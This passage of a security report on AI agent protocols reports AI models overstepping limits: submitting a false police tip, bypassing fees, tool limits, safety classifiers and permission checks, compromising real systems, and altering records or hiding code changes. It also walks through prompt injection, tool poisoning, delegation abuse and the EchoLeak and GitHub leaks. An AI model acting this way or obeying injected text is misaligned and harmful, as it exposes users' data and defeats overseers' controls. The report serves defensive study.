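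Readers also disagree about what section 13.1 covers. AGNTCY, an open-source project on agent infrastructure, interprets it in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) as requiring authorisation checks on every A2A operation. On that reading, a careful developer would already refuse the second client's message. However, AGNTCY's four examples all concern tasks, and neither reading settles who owns a conversation. Section 13.1 needs clearer wording in any case, because informed readers interpret it differently.

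### Identity lost along a delegation chain

An A2A login covers a single connection, so each agent can identify its caller but not its caller's caller. This becomes dangerous when an agent further down the chain needs its own login.

For example, a support worker asks about a parcel that is stuck at the border. The company's support agent asks the courier's agent, which passes the question to a customs broker's agent. The broker's agent needs access to the company's customs account, so it sets its task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. The login request travels back along the chain and appears to the worker to come from the company's own support agent. The protocol has no field that identifies the agent that needs the login or the agents in between. The worker obtains the credential and sends it down the chain. An attacker who controls the courier's agent can keep a copy of the credential and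 use it later.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record that travels with the task and names the original user and each agent in the chain. Any request for a login would have to include the record, so that the worker and the customs service could see who was asking. They also propose restricting the credential to one service and one agent, which would make the courier's copy useless.

No single agent can make this repair. The courier's agent could record the chain in its own format, but the other agents would have to be able to read that format and reject tasks that lack the record.

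### Skills that nobody checks

An Agent Card describes each skill with an identifier, a name, a description and tags, all written by the card's publisher. A signature on the card shows who published it, but not whether the agent has those skills. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, calls an unsigned card "a suggestion" in its guide to A2A 1.0, and even a signed card is little more than a suggestion about the agent's skills.

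An attacker could publish a signed card that offers customs clearance and wait for a client to choose it. The client would send its shipping documents. The attacker's agent would then copy them, return an invented form and report the task as completed, without any message in the exchange breaking a protocol rule.

To fix this, Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign a statement tying a skill to a particular agent and key for a fixed period. Clients would have to verify this statement before handing over a sensitive task. They would need to get the third party's key from a source they had configured in advance, since an attacker could put a link to a false key on the card. The team acknowledges that such a statement doesn't guarantee how an agent behaves while it runs. A genuine customs agent could still steal the documents, though the client would know who had vouched for it.

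The other eight findings include update streams that can continue after a client has lost access, agents that wait for one another in a circle, and paused tasks that never time out. The circular waits and missing timeouts can make a service unavailable but don't expose data, so the 11 findings aren't equally serious.

The team machine-checked only the three repairs described above. They modelled conversation ownership and skill statements in Alloy and delegation in TLA+, two languages that let a program search the possible states of a small model. Each model reached a state that violated the security property when it included only A2A's existing protections, but the property held once the team added the proposed rule. The team has not yet verified the other repairs or tested whether any of them would break existing SDKs.

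These findings all concern the specification. Lotfi and colleagues didn't attack deployed agents, so their results can't show how many of those agents mix up their clients' conversations. They reported the ownership and identity gaps to A2A's maintainers and are working with the project's steering committee on changes to the specification.

### Eleven principles for five protocols

Lotfi and colleagues judge A2A by its own goals, whereas Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, apply 11 principles that they believe every agent protocol should satisfy. They examined MCP, A2A and the less prominent ANP, ACP-Cap and ACP-Client (which connects code editors to coding agents).

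| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Identity | No action succeeds for a party without a verified identity |
| Capability attestation | Lists of tools and skills carry cryptographic proof of who declared them |
| Delegation monotonicity | An agent delegates no more than its own capabilities |
| Prompt integrity | Outside text cannot change the agent's controlling instructions |
| Consent | The user explicitly approves sensitive operations beforehand |
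| Audit | Every operation leaves a record |
| Fail-secure defaults | Errors lead to the most restrictive behaviour |
| Credential integrity | Closing a session revokes its credentials |
| Wire format | Every message has a defined structure |
| Session lifecycle | The rules cover every state of a session, including suspension and recovery |
| Composition safety | Security properties survive when protocols are joined |

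Zheng and Zhang translated each specification into a TLA+ model and added an attacker who can inject instructions, forge lists of capabilities and pass on too much authority. They then tested each principle separately with a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of actions in a small system. It found 33 violations at the specification level.

The study sorts the violations it finds into four classes. A finding is "spec-mandated" if the protocol requires the property with a MUST, and "spec-recommended" if it uses a SHOULD. "Hardening" findings concern rules the protocol never had, such as a limit on what an A2A agent may delegate. "Completeness" findings concern whole areas that a protocol leaves largely undefined, such as ANP's message format. Maintainers can use these classes to treat a broken MUST as a bug and a missing rule as a proposed addition to the protocol.

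Of the nine examples that Zheng and Zhang list, only two involve a MUST, both in MCP. Most of the others show that a protocol lacks a protection they consider necessary, so a reader who disagrees with a principle can discount its violations. They also describe ACP-Cap as failing four of only seven principles checked, so the total of 33 violations isn't a failure rate of 33 out of 55.

### A worked case of delegation

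Delegation monotonicity is the principle with the clearest mathematical form. For any two different agents *A* and *B*,

delegation[*A*][*B*] ⊆ original_caps[*A*].

*A* may delegate to *B* only capabilities that *A* originally had. Suppose *A* is the support agent, with the capabilities {read order 4812, email customers}, and *B* is the courier's agent. *A* may delegate {read order 4812}, but if a hostile ticket leads it to delegate {read order 4812, read all orders}, it breaks the rule, because *A* could never read all orders. *B* could then read them all if the order system relied on *A* to determine what the courier may see. A2A doesn't define the scope of a delegation, so *B* receives no set of permissions to compare with *A*'s.

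The rule requires only that the delegated permissions be a subset of the delegator's, so the support agent could give the courier all of its own permissions, including the power to email customers, and still comply. Least privilege would require it to delegate only access to the order.

In longer chains, however, the formula is stricter than the principle the paper describes, which is that passing on a capability must not widen its scope. Suppose the courier's agent passes its access to order 4812 to a subcontractor's agent. The scope stays the same, but the formula counts this ordinary subcontracting as a violation because the courier's original capabilities never included that order. A protocol that adopted the principle would need to compare each delegation with the capabilities the delegating agent holds at that moment, including those it has received from other agents.

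### How joining two protocols breaks a property

Zheng and Zhang regard composition safety as their most important idea. Two systems can each have a security property and lose it once a program passes requests between them. Zheng and Zhang call such a program a bridge.

For example, the support company wants no customer record to leave without a person's approval. Its support agent, which uses MCP tools, meets this requirement because the host asks an employee to approve every email. The company also has a reporting agent, reachable over A2A, that emails weekly statistics to partners without asking anyone. This agent meets the requirement too, because it has no access to customer records.

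The company now adds a bridge that lets the support agent hand tasks to the reporting agent. An attacker requests the customer list in a support ticket. The support agent queries the database, which it may do without approval, and passes the records to the reporting agent as a task. The support agent hasn't sent an email, so the host doesn't ask an employee for approval. The reporting agent then emails the records to the address in the task without needing approval, as it does with any report.

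Each system had been safe for its own reason. The bridge left the host's check in place but let customer records reach the reporting agent, which had been safe because none could. Tests of either system alone would still pass. The reporting agent is now a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf.

Zheng and Zhang built five models of combined protocols and checked 21 properties across them. Twenty failed. The other, a form of isolation between federated agents, held because of how they had built the model. The worst pattern was a chain of tool servers, in which one server forwards calls to another. All five of its properties failed, including one about forwarding credentials. In such a chain, text that an attacker plants on the far server reaches the client through a server the client trusts.

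The figure of 20 out of 21 overstates how often joining protocols creates a new problem. In the paper's main example, an injected instruction in MCP leads an A2A agent to delegate too much. But according to the paper, A2A has no limit on delegation even when used alone, so the bridge gives an attacker a new way to exploit an existing gap. The loss of consent is a better example of how joining protocols can remove a property that each had on its own.

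Protocol pivoting is a related term from *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, an individual contributor's draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, and not an adopted standard. The draft describes pivoting as lateral movement across protocols, in which an attacker uses a foothold in one system to reach others. In the example, the ticket gives the attacker influence over an MCP agent, and the A2A connection extends that influence to an agent that never reads tickets.

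The models in Zheng and Zhang's study contain only two or three agents and two capabilities. A violation in such a small system is a valid counterexample, but a property that holds there could fail in a larger one. The study dates from March 2026, before MCP's July revision. Its credential principle, for instance, concerns closing sessions, which MCP no longer has. The team also ran 42 tests on SDKs and reference servers but is withholding the detailed results until the developers have had time to respond. The published evidence therefore concerns models of the specifications more than running software.

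### Which protections belong in the protocol

Lotfi and colleagues want A2A to require conversation ownership, a record of the delegation chain and skill verification. They argue that leaving these to implementers creates exploitable gaps in systems that follow every rule. The security company Mindgard makes a similar argument about MCP in *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026). A requirement missing from a specification can leave the same flaw in every implementation built from it, whereas a check missing from one server is a single bug.

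MCP's designers have good reasons for leaving more to hosts and servers. Access policies differ between companies, and some servers have no user accounts, so they couldn't obey a rule that each item must belong to a user. A mandatory rule that nobody can test from outside may also give customers false confidence.

Whether a protection belongs in the protocol depends largely on whether one party can provide it alone. A record of the delegation chain works only if independent companies produce and check it in the same way, so it belongs in the protocol or in a shared extension. The courier can enforce conversation ownership on its own server without anyone's cooperation, so the case for a mandatory rule is weaker there. It is still reasonable, because developers would know from a MUST that the check is necessary, and customers could cite the rule when the check is missing.

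A2A's maintainers may end up using both approaches. Besides work on the specification, the project's roadmap includes "security and deployment best practices", according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*.

### The July 2026 revision as a test case

MCP's 2026-07-28 revision moved in both directions, with stricter rules for logins and more responsibility for developers who store data between calls.

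The revision introduced the issuer check for logins. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds that a client must store its credentials under the name of the authorisation server that issued them and must never use them with another. If a hostile tool server directs the client to an attacker's login page, the client can no longer present its existing credentials there. Not all authorisation servers send the issuer, so the Agentic AI Foundation overstates the protection when it writes that the issuer check "closes an entire class of mix-up attacks".

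The revision also removed sessions. Previously, a server could give a client a session identifier, and anyone who obtained it could impersonate the user. In *The New MCP Specification*, Akamai researchers Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri count this attack as eliminated, but add that developers must now build their own secure way to track work in progress.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends using a handle, a name that a tool returns and the model supplies in later calls. For example, the support company's email server might create a draft, return the handle `draft_91`, and expect the model to pass it to a `send_draft` tool. The protocol treats a handle as ordinary text. It advises servers to check on every call that the caller may use the handle, but this advice is non-normative.

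If the email server doesn't check the caller, anyone who learns or guesses `draft_91` can use another employee's draft. Handles are also easier to expose than the old session identifiers, because they appear in the text the model reads. The maintainers consider this an advantage, since the model can carry a handle from one tool to another. But a hostile ticket could also contain an instruction to include the handle in a reply. A leaked handle poses little risk if the server checks the caller.

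The rules are stricter when a server needs more information in the middle of a call. The server can send the client a `requestState` string that records its progress, and the client returns the string with the requested information. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), servers MUST treat the returned string as if an attacker controlled it. If the string affects access or business decisions, servers MUST also protect it against tampering and reject any altered version.

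However, the protocol only recommends (SHOULD) tying the string to a particular user. For example, the string might record that a manager has approved a mailing to all customers. A cryptographic seal proves that the email server created the string, but not for whom. Without the recommended check, another employee who obtained the string could return it with the same request and send the mailing under the manager's approval.

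Zavodchik and colleagues, writing before the final release, object that MCP leaves protection to each developer because it doesn't prescribe a method. The SDKs now provide some of that protection. According to the Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, the official Python SDK seals each outgoing string and verifies each returned one, so developers who use it don't have to design their own seal.

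The clearest failure concerns Tasks, the optional extension for slow operations. A server returns a task identifier, which the client later uses to request the result. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to return a completed task's result on request, but the steps it lists don't include checking who is asking.

SEP-2663, the proposal behind the extension, said that servers MUST check authorisation on every task request. Mindgard found that the extension's text omits this rule but repeats the proposal's other three security points word for word. According to Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026), the company discovered the omission on 27 July, the day before the release, and reported it to the maintainers on 30 July.

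The conformance suite had already excluded the rule, because testers can't determine a server's internal access policy from its messages. SEP-2484's exemption rests on the same limit. But the exclusion doesn't explain why the rule disappeared from the text, since the suite also excluded the requirement that task identifiers be hard to guess, and that requirement is still there. Mindgard therefore considers the omission an accident.

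Removing sessions made the omission more serious. The proposal, published by the Model Context Protocol, explains that a task could have belonged to a session, but without sessions it has no natural boundary. If a server can't tell its callers apart, the task's identifier is the only protection. Anyone who finds the identifier in a log can read the result, answer questions sent as part of the task, or cancel it.

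MCP's general rules still require tool servers to have proper access controls and to keep data from "unauthorized parties". Mindgard argues that the second requirement is about checking login tokens and doesn't limit callers to their own tasks. The wording is broader than that, but it doesn't define who is unauthorised. A server that treats every logged-in user as authorised could claim to comply while showing one customer's results to another.

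The revision's effect therefore depends on the deployment. If the support company's servers have a single user account, the stricter login rules probably matter more, because no other user's drafts or tasks could leak. If a provider runs one server for hundreds of companies, a missing ownership check could expose all of them to one another, so the provider needs to test for it before adopting handles or Tasks.

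### Security rules without a pass mark

The current version of MCP has normative security requirements, including its rules on issuers, stored credentials and `requestState`, and several of these rules are precise enough to test. Clients MUST also distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server. The IETF draft that describes protocol pivoting states that MCP "does not define normative security requirements", which, taken literally, is wrong for the current version.

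Some of MCP's most important security rules are too vague for a tester to decide whether a server has complied. The best example is the rule that servers MUST "sanitize tool outputs", which doesn't specify what to remove.

A tester who sees only messages also can't tell whether the server sanitised a text, because the messages don't include the original. If the ticket server returns harmless text, it may have removed something dangerous, or there may have been nothing to remove. The tester could plant a hostile ticket first, but a protocol test doesn't have access to the ticket database. Even then, the server might block the planted sentence but miss a paraphrase, or it might deliberately return the sentence because a support worker needs to see what the customer wrote.

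Zheng and Zhang classify the lack of sanitisation in MCP's reference SDK as a violation of a MUST requirement. Their MCP tests include checking source code for missing sanitisation, which avoids the limits of testing through messages alone. The finding is a fair warning to developers who assume that the SDK sanitises for them. But the requirement applies to servers, and developers can add their own sanitisation on top of the SDK, so checking the SDK alone can't show whether a given server complies.

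For some tools, a developer can replace the vague duty with a testable one. MCP lets a server publish an output schema, which formally describes a tool's structured results, and the server MUST then follow it. If the schema for a parcel's status allows only "in transit", "delivered" or "lost", a test can confirm that the structured result contains nothing else, and an attacker can't put an instruction in that field. The body of a support ticket can't be restricted this way, because customers have to be able to write freely.

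## Harmful instructions inside valid messages and agents that overstep unprompted

An LLM agent can do harm even when every message is valid. The body of a support ticket, for example, has to be free text, and an LLM can't reliably treat free text as information only, so it sometimes follows instructions in the ticket. An agent can also do harm without being attacked, by taking a step that seemed to serve its task but that nobody had allowed.

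### One sequence for instructions and data

An LLM receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The host inserts markers to show which parts come from the company, the user or a tool, and developers train models to ignore commands in the tool parts. But the markers are tokens too, and the model processes all tokens with the same computation. The markers make the model less likely to obey a stranger's command, but it still can.

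Databases once had a similar problem, a form of command injection. Developers solved it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. LLMs in general use don't have separate channels for instructions and data.

Such a channel would also help an agent less than it helped databases, because a customer's ticket is both data and a legitimate source of requests. A customer might ask in a ticket for the replacement to go to a different address, and the company wants the agent to act on that. The agent has to judge what this customer is allowed to request, so that it accepts a new delivery address but refuses to send a copy of the customer list.

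### How injected text arrives

Injected text often arrives in a tool result, as the hostile ticket does. Researchers demonstrated a nearly identical attack on an MCP server for Supabase, a database service. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), text in a support ticket could lead AI tools such as the code editor Cursor to expose private tables. The attack worked because the server had direct access to the database and offered more tools and privileges than the job required.

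A tool description reaches the model before anyone has called a tool. Suppose the support company adds a fourth server with one tool, a calendar of public holidays, and the tool's description also states that all outgoing email must go to an archive address. The host places this description in the same context as the description of `send_email`. When a support worker asks the agent to write to a customer, the model may enter the archive address as the recipient. This attack is called tool poisoning, and it can work even if the agent never calls the calendar tool.

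MCP's isolation of servers doesn't prevent this attack. The calendar server can't see the conversation, but the model still receives what every server supplies. Clients must also distrust the description of a tool's behaviour unless the server is trusted, but this doesn't help much. A host can avoid basing its approval rules on the description, but it still has to show the description to the model, which has no other source of information about what the tool does.

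An attacker can also put the instruction in the input schema, which the Coalition for Secure AI treats as a separate threat. For example, the calendar tool's schema could require an argument called `context` and describe it as the conversation so far. A model that fills it in sends the server the text that isolation was supposed to withhold. A schema check would approve this call and reject one without the argument.

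Over A2A, injected text can arrive in an honest agent's reply. If a customer writes an instruction into a delivery note, the courier's agent might copy the note into its report on the parcel. The support agent would then receive the customer's instruction in a message from a business partner. The courier's login and signed Agent Card establish which agent sent the report, but not who wrote each sentence in it.

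### What a schema check sees

In the running example, the tool descriptions are honest and only the ticket is hostile. A program that checks each message against its schema would see the following:

| Step | Content that matters | What the schema check sees |
|---|---|---|
| Servers list their tools | Three honest descriptions | Valid names, descriptions and schemas |
| Model calls `get_ticket` | Ticket 4812 | One argument, of the right type |
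| Ticket server replies | A complaint and a request for the customer list | One item of text |
| Model calls the query tool | A query for all customers | A text argument |
| Database server replies | The customer records | A result in the expected format |
| Model calls `send_email` | An outside address and the records | A well-formed address and a text body |

The attack takes effect between the third and fourth steps, while the model is producing its next output. The ticket server has already replied and the database server has not yet received anything, so there is no message to check when the agent adopts the stranger's request. By the fourth step, the query looks like any other query the agent has permission to make.

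### Tool poisoning in 2025

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models act on poisoned tool descriptions. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and used LLMs to help write 1,348 test cases, which they checked by hand. Each case pairs a harmless user request with one poisoned tool. The researchers added that tool's description to the model's prompt, alongside those of the server's legitimate tools, and recorded which tools the model called. An attack succeeds if the model uses a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action.

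The attack success rate averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks kept the user's intended call but changed one of its arguments, as in the archive example. These succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that made the model add an unrelated harmful call, such as reading a secret key before creating a file, succeeded less often.

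Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the planted text, possibly without noticing anything wrong. In another 18.9% of the failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count these as failures because such a call is easier to notice, but the tool's description still influenced the model, so the success rate understates how often poisoned descriptions affected models' behaviour.

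They also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their data support this for reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Turning reasoning on raised the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested. The evidence on size is weaker, because the rates with reasoning on were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6% from the smallest model to the largest.

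Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that plants them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b with reasoning, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the texts written for MCPTox. The InjecAgent texts contained only a command, while the MCPTox texts also specified when to act and included a plausible reason. A model that resists attacks designed for one route can therefore still be vulnerable to attacks designed for another.

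MCPTox tested only models from 2025 or earlier and recorded what each model tried to do, without a host that might have asked for approval. Its rates are a baseline for models of that time. Other research of the period also found high rates. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, a survey by Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues (2025), cites a study in which injections adapted to the defences succeeded at least half the time.

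### Attack success rates in 2026

The best recent figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models. Several model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped create it. The benchmark consists of competition attacks that worked against several models. An attack succeeds if it makes the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making a payment.

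Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and a system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests. The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
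|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. So a company's choice of model can change its exposure to known attacks by a factor of 20 or more. Anthropic published the comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The conditions did not obviously favour Claude, because the Claude models ran without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards.

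Fable 5.1 did worst when it operated a computer through the screen, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, the category closest to the support agent. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it included.

These rates are a limited guide to the risk for a deployed agent. Fable 5.1's figures rest on only five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs. More importantly, the attacks are fixed and were written against other models. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions did not target, because attackers tailor their texts to the targeted models, which then score worse. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that the rates measure only how well known attacks work when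 reused. An attacker who adapts to the model and its defences may do better.

The drop from 36.5% in MCPTox to 0.1% here also does not measure a year's progress, because the two benchmarks use different attacks and scenarios, and MCPTox planted its text in tool descriptions. Comparing models within the Gray Swan benchmark is more informative. The rate within 15 attempts there fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for its successor.

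### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, about 1,000, for the same chance. But a script can file 1,000 support tickets at almost no cost if the company doesn't limit them.

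Real attempts are not fully independent. If they were, Fable 5's rate of 0.6% for one attempt would imply 8.6% for 15 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 6.5%. For Opus 5, the same formula gives 5.8%, and the measured rate was 4.8%. This is probably partly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeating an attack on a hard one adds little. In the extreme case, every attempt would succeed against 1% of agents and no attempt would succeed against the rest, so 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent would still have only a 1% chance of success. Such differences pull the result below the 63% expected from independent attempts, while an attacker who learns from each failure can push it higher.

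Whether the outcomes are independent matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which company falls victim. If 1,000 companies run similar agents and each has a 1% chance of following the instructions in a particular email, the attacker can expect ten successes from one mailing, even if the outcomes are correlated. Anthropic makes a similar point about an email sent to a thousand inboxes.

The acceptable attack success rate depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. If the support agent can only issue refunds of up to ten euros, the company might tolerate a rate of 1%. If it can send the whole customer list, one success is enough to leak the list, and the company can't undo the leak.

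### EchoLeak and the GitHub MCP leak

In 2025, security researchers demonstrated two leaks in widely used products. Neither is known to have led to a theft, but both show how one agent can receive a harmful instruction while having access to private data and a way to send that data out.

Aim Labs found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. The attacker sent an employee an email that contained instructions for the model, and Microsoft's filter for such instructions failed to stop it. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email together with confidential material. The model then placed some of that material in the web address of an image, and loading the image sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own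 servers before Aim Labs published the findings in June 2025, and said that no customers were affected.

The GitHub case involved MCP directly. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in most public ones. Invariant Labs planted an instruction in an issue in a public repository. When the repository's owner asked an agent to look through the open issues, the agent followed the instruction, collecting information from the owner's private repositories and publishing it in the public one. GitHub's MCP server had carried out each request as made, using the owner's access rights.

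Invariant Labs therefore argued that patching the server alone could not solve the problem, and recommended that an agent work with only one repository per session. GitHub later added an optional lockdown mode to the server, which withholds content in public repositories written by anyone without permission to change the code. This mode uses GitHub's account system to establish who wrote the content, which the text itself can't prove. However, the agent no longer sees bug reports from strangers, which are often the reason for asking it to read the issues. The support company could hardly use such a rule, since almost all of its tickets come from outsiders.

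### Unintended actions without an attacker

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed harm that its models caused unprompted. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal.

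In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages during a routine automated test on 18 July. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

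Anthropic's instructions forbade logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not all form submissions. A ban on all forms would have prevented the tip, but it would also have blocked harmless uses such as searching a site. Lists of forbidden actions tend to have gaps like this because whoever writes them has to foresee each harmful action. A person given the same assignment would have known without a rule not to invent evidence in a murder case. The website received an ordinary form with text in the right fields.

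The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

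Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to what it calls persistence, where a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This explains the evaded fees and tool limits well, but it fits the police tip less well because no restriction was blocking the model. In that case, the model seems to have treated a real form as material for an exercise.

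More serious cases have occurred during cybersecurity evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one such test, and Anthropic's models have also compromised outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the incidents at both companies suggest the models were acting to complete their evaluations, not to pursue independent goals. One Anthropic model stopped part of its attack when it found that the account it had entered was unrelated to the exercise.

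The UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate doesn't apply to a support agent, because the institute had asked the model to break into something, deliberately given it internet access, and tested it without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models.

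But the causes of the earlier incidents may also apply to a support agent. In its own assessment, Anthropic identified two recurring problems. Models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. A support agent could take such actions without any hacking. For example, if the database rejects a query about a customer, the agent might get the same record through the reporting tool. The worker would get an answer through valid calls, but the agent would have bypassed the company's access rule.

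### How far training helps

Training has reduced the success of known injections, as the Gray Swan results show, but the record on unprompted overstepping is more mixed. In Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) did slightly worse overall than Opus 5, although it resisted injections better. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but it accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. This matters for a support agent because anyone who files a ticket can claim that a manager has already approved the request.

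Anthropic also monitored Mythos 5.1 in use inside the company. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started further agents with permission checks switched off for the same purpose. All this occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, counting only the cases that the monitoring caught. At a rate of 0.01%, a company whose agents produce a million responses a month would see about 100 cases a month, with no attacker involved.

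Developers can train away a specific behaviour once they have a test for it, but agents can still fail in situations the test leaves out. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on earlier tests in which models had resorted to blackmail, though the same post presents new case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

Test results may also misrepresent behaviour in deployment, because models can often tell they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis found that in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural tests, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of whether this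 awareness makes the model behave better or worse. The hacking incidents suggest that mistaking a real situation for a test is also dangerous, since those models discounted signs that their targets were real.

Anthropic is changing its training in response to the October cases. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also now runs a separate classifier during tests that blocks attempts to escape the test environment before the tool call runs. This control can still work when the model's judgement fails, which is also the reason for rules that track where untrusted data may go.

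Better judgement also can't replace facts that the agent never receives, such as the news that the catalogue firm's contract has ended.

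## Permissions for agents and the tools they call

A company can turn some of the facts an agent lacks into rules and have a separate program check every tool call against them. The program only has to determine whether the company permits the call, so it doesn't need to recognise a hostile ticket, and nothing written in the ticket changes the rules.

### Five decisions about one call

Suppose the support agent is working on ticket 4812 and produces a call to `send_email`. Five decisions should come before the email leaves:

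| Decision | In the support example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which user | The support worker who opened the ticket | The company's login system |
| Which agent | The support agent, not another program | Credentials that belong to the agent's client |
| Which tool | `send_email`, but not `delete_customer` | A list of permitted tools |
| Which arguments | A message to the ticket's author | A rule that compares the recipient with company records |
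| Which resource | The support mailbox, not the press office's | Access control on the mail server |

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers that never check a caller's authorisation, and others that check once and store the result, so that a later caller can use access that an earlier caller obtained.

An agent that takes messages from several people also needs a way to verify who sent each one. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) checks the sender's identity. In five of its nine test scenarios, someone impersonated the agent's owner. A rule that checks only a tool call's arguments couldn't distinguish these requests from the owner's, but the identity check blocked all five.

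### What an access token establishes

MCP uses OAuth to authorise access between the user, the client and the server. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to a service without handing over a password, a grant the Agentic AI Foundation describes as "authority on loan". The client first contacts the server without a token, and the server replies with a 401 error and the address of a document that names its authorisation server. Once the user has logged in there and approved the access, the client attaches its access token to every later request.

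An access token is limited by its scope, audience and lifetime. A scope names a type of access, such as `mail:send`. The audience is the server that the token is for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to name that server when they request a token, and requires servers to reject tokens issued for any other. However, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that binding a token to its audience works only if the authorisation server supports it. Short lifetimes are recommended (a SHOULD rule) but not required. They limit how long a thief can use a stolen token, but do little against a hijacked agent whose client can keep obtaining new ones.

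When a token has too few scopes, the server returns a 403 error that lists the missing ones, and the client can request a new token. According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), clients following the July revision include the scopes they already requested in this new request. This suits agents that work for hours across several systems, but an agent's access tends to grow as a result. An agent that needed permission to export customer data for one task keeps requesting that permission during the next, unless the company starts each task with a fresh grant.

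When the support agent emails the customer list to a stranger, its token passes all of these checks. The worker logged in and agreed to `mail:send`, the token is for the email server, and it hasn't expired. This is good evidence that the worker let the agent send email, but it is no evidence that the worker wanted this email, because the worker consented at login, perhaps before anyone had written ticket 4812.

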